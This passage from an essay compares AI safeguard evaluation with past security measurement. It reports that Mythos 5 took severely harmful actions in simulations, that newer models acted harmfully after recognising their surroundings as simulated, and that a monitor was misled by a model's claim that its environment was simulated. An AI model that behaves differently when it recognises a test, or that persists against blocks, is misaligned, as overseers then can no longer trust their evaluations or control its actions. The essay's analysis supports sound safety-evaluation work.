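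OpenAI's jailbreak tests are better designed in one respect. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the model could not have learned that attacker's methods. MITRE could use the same idea.

Even so, both companies have found important failures outside their tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways once a limited number of staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. Anthropic's pre-release audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in its four incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Both companies now test for these failures, which is roughly the method Böhme recommends, but the next failure may be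 of another kind. The National Academies warn that extrapolating from even the most carefully chosen test cases is unreliable when evaluators can't see inside a system.

Covert tests at airports avoided some of these problems because they included the machines, the procedures and the staff on an ordinary shift. An AI developer could do the same by having a separate team send suspicious requests through normal customer accounts, with harmless information in place of anything dangerous, without warning the people who watch the alerts. The team would learn whether the filters were on, whether anyone noticed the requests and how long it took. OpenAI already has groups of its strongest models continually test the isolation of its research systems. These tests are valuable, but they measure how staff respond only if the staff don't know which alarms come from the testers.

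Testing a model's own behaviour this way is harder, because the model may recognise the test. In one of the simulations Anthropic built from its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. But whenever the newer models acted harmfully in a copy of the worst incident, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so we can't tell from this result whether they would have held back in real ones.

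### When several protections fail together

Defence in depth is most effective when the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a developer has three layers, and each fails to stop a dangerous action 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance that a single cause disables all of them, they fail together about one time in a thousand. Ordinary use would almost never reveal the difference, just as insurance claims rarely reveal the risk of an event that hits many policyholders at once.

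AI safeguards can fail together for several reasons. If a developer uses an estimate of a model's abilities to decide how closely to isolate and monitor it, one underestimate can weaken both safeguards. A monitor may also accept the same bad reasoning as the model it watches. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on records of its three main incidents. The filters sold with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and another set would have blocked two. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that the environment was simulated.

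These results also share a weakness with Australia's 85% figure. They show that a safeguard would have blocked what the model did, but not whether it would have blocked what the model would have tried next. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 looked for another approach whenever one failed.

Every user of a hosted model also depends on the same system. A jailbreak that works for one customer may work for all of them, so a hundred million customers without a serious incident can't be counted as independent trials. The lesson about shared failure therefore applies more strongly here than it did to firms that bought the same login product.

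### What developers can measure that security teams cannot

AI developers have some advantages over the security managers of the past fifty years. Many victims of data theft never notice it or don't report it, but a developer that hosts its model on computers it controls can record everything the model does and search the records later.

Anthropic's investigation shows that searching records can find incidents but can also miss some. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. That search left out a set of records that also involved internet access, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

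Few victims of hacking could do anything comparable. But a search that found four out of four known incidents could still miss up to 53% of all incidents, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic could measure the miss rate much more precisely by hiding a few hundred artificial incidents among the records and counting how many the search finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports operations that the company disrupted in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. Without a similar check, readers can't tell from a count of disrupted operations what share went unnoticed.

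A developer can also change a hosted model for everyone at once. Firms take weeks or months to install a software patch, and attackers exploit the delay. But if a developer fixes a jailbreak on its own servers, customers don't have to do anything. A mistake can spread just as quickly, as it did with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

Developers can also randomize, though they seem to use this advantage least in public. They could assign two versions of a safeguard to accounts at random, which would avoid the confounding that spoils insurance data, and count common, mild failures, such as deleting a file without permission. If this happens in one task in 10,000 and a new monitor halves the rate, a trial would need about 470,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI ran one simulation with more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, so a company with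 many customers could readily run a trial of the size needed.

Withholding a weapons filter from half of all users would be wrong, so randomized trials have to use outcomes that do little harm. Their results are therefore only proxies for whether a safeguard prevents catastrophe. A monitor that halves careless deletions may do nothing about deliberate sabotage, much as anti-phishing training can reduce clicks on phishing links without preventing a breach.

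### Few attackers, and models that anyone can download

Large amounts of data don't help if the risk comes from very few people. If ten capable people a year try to misuse a model for mass harm, and a safeguard has an independent 90% chance of stopping each of them, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. A developer could use millions of test prompts to measure a refusal rate to a tenth of a percentage point and still not know whether the safeguard's chance of stopping each of those ten people is 90% or 50%. The developer also can't learn from past successes, because no such person has yet succeeded.

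A developer loses most of its advantages when people can download its model and run it on their own computers. It can't record what they do, repair a weakness in every copy or compare two safeguards in a randomized trial, and users can remove the safeguards. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that OpenAI delayed such a model for more safety tests because the release would be irreversible.

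Downloadable models also reduce what a safeguard on a hosted model can achieve. If the safeguard blocks 90% of would-be attackers, but 60% of those it blocks can get equivalent help from a downloadable model, it reduces successful misuse by 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, even though its own records would still show 90% blocked. As with an airport checkpoint, the benefit depends on what people do after they are stopped.

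### Whether to put a number on the risk

Some researchers want developers to manage AI risk as other dangerous industries do. A developer would decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, estimate the risk from each model, and add safeguards until the estimate fell below the limit. It would do much of this before the final training run, when changes are cheaper. The estimate might take the same form as FAIR:

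added yearly risk = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success

With invented figures of 20 attempts, 10% and 0.1%, the added risk is 0.2% a year. Without safeguards it would be 2%.

The case for such a model is that developers already make these estimates implicitly whenever they call a risk "very low". Writing the estimates down shows where people disagree and lets developers compare safeguards. In this example, halving the share of attempts that get past the safeguards halves the added risk, whatever the other two figures are.

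The case against this calculation comes from the history of ALE. If each of the three figures is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 1.3%. A developer with a limit of 0.1% would not know whether it had met that limit. The National Academies' objection that cyber risk is not random also applies, since the actions of a handful of determined people are not like random equipment failures. A developer under commercial pressure could also adjust the guesses until they gave the answer it wanted, a danger already visible in the National Bureau of Standards' 1974 fraud estimate.

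Supporters of safety cases prefer an argument that others can examine step by step. A reviewer can then accept one step and reject another, as METR did after Anthropic gave it unpublished material. OpenAI now thinks developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. But a well-written argument can persuade people without being testable. "The model is isolated" is useful only if the developer also says how it checks the isolation, how often, and what result would make it stop. Böhme's approach to security proofs, which uses every successful attack to correct the assumption that failed, would suit a safety case well.

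Developers who set ability thresholds don't have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments that appear in several developers' policies, such as halting development if a dangerous ability emerges before suitable protections are ready, and testing models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities. Abilities are easier to measure than catastrophic risk, and a threshold set in advance is harder to argue away. But a threshold determines when a model needs safeguards, not whether they are good enough, and it fails if the developer misjudges the model, as OpenAI did before July. Developers can also change their thresholds. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The changes may well improve the framework,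 but they will make it harder for outsiders to compare one year with the next, as happened when Australia changed its maturity levels.

Others would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to limit damage and recover. The National Academies recommend designing computer systems so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest. Faster patching, tested backups and early detection of disease outbreaks would help whether attackers use a hosted model, a downloadable one or no AI at all. People can also test many of these measures directly, for instance by switching off a hospital's main system and timing the recovery. Resilience can't replace safeguards against a disaster that is too fast or too large to recover from, and developers still need another way to decide whether to release a particular model.

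The proposals are compatible, since a safety case could include a threshold for action, a numerical estimate with its full range, and an account of what would limit the damage if the safeguards failed. The security record supports using numbers for what developers can measure, such as how much traffic a filter covers and how quickly staff respond to a hidden test. It gives much less support to a single figure for the chance of catastrophe, or to a label such as "very low" used in its place.
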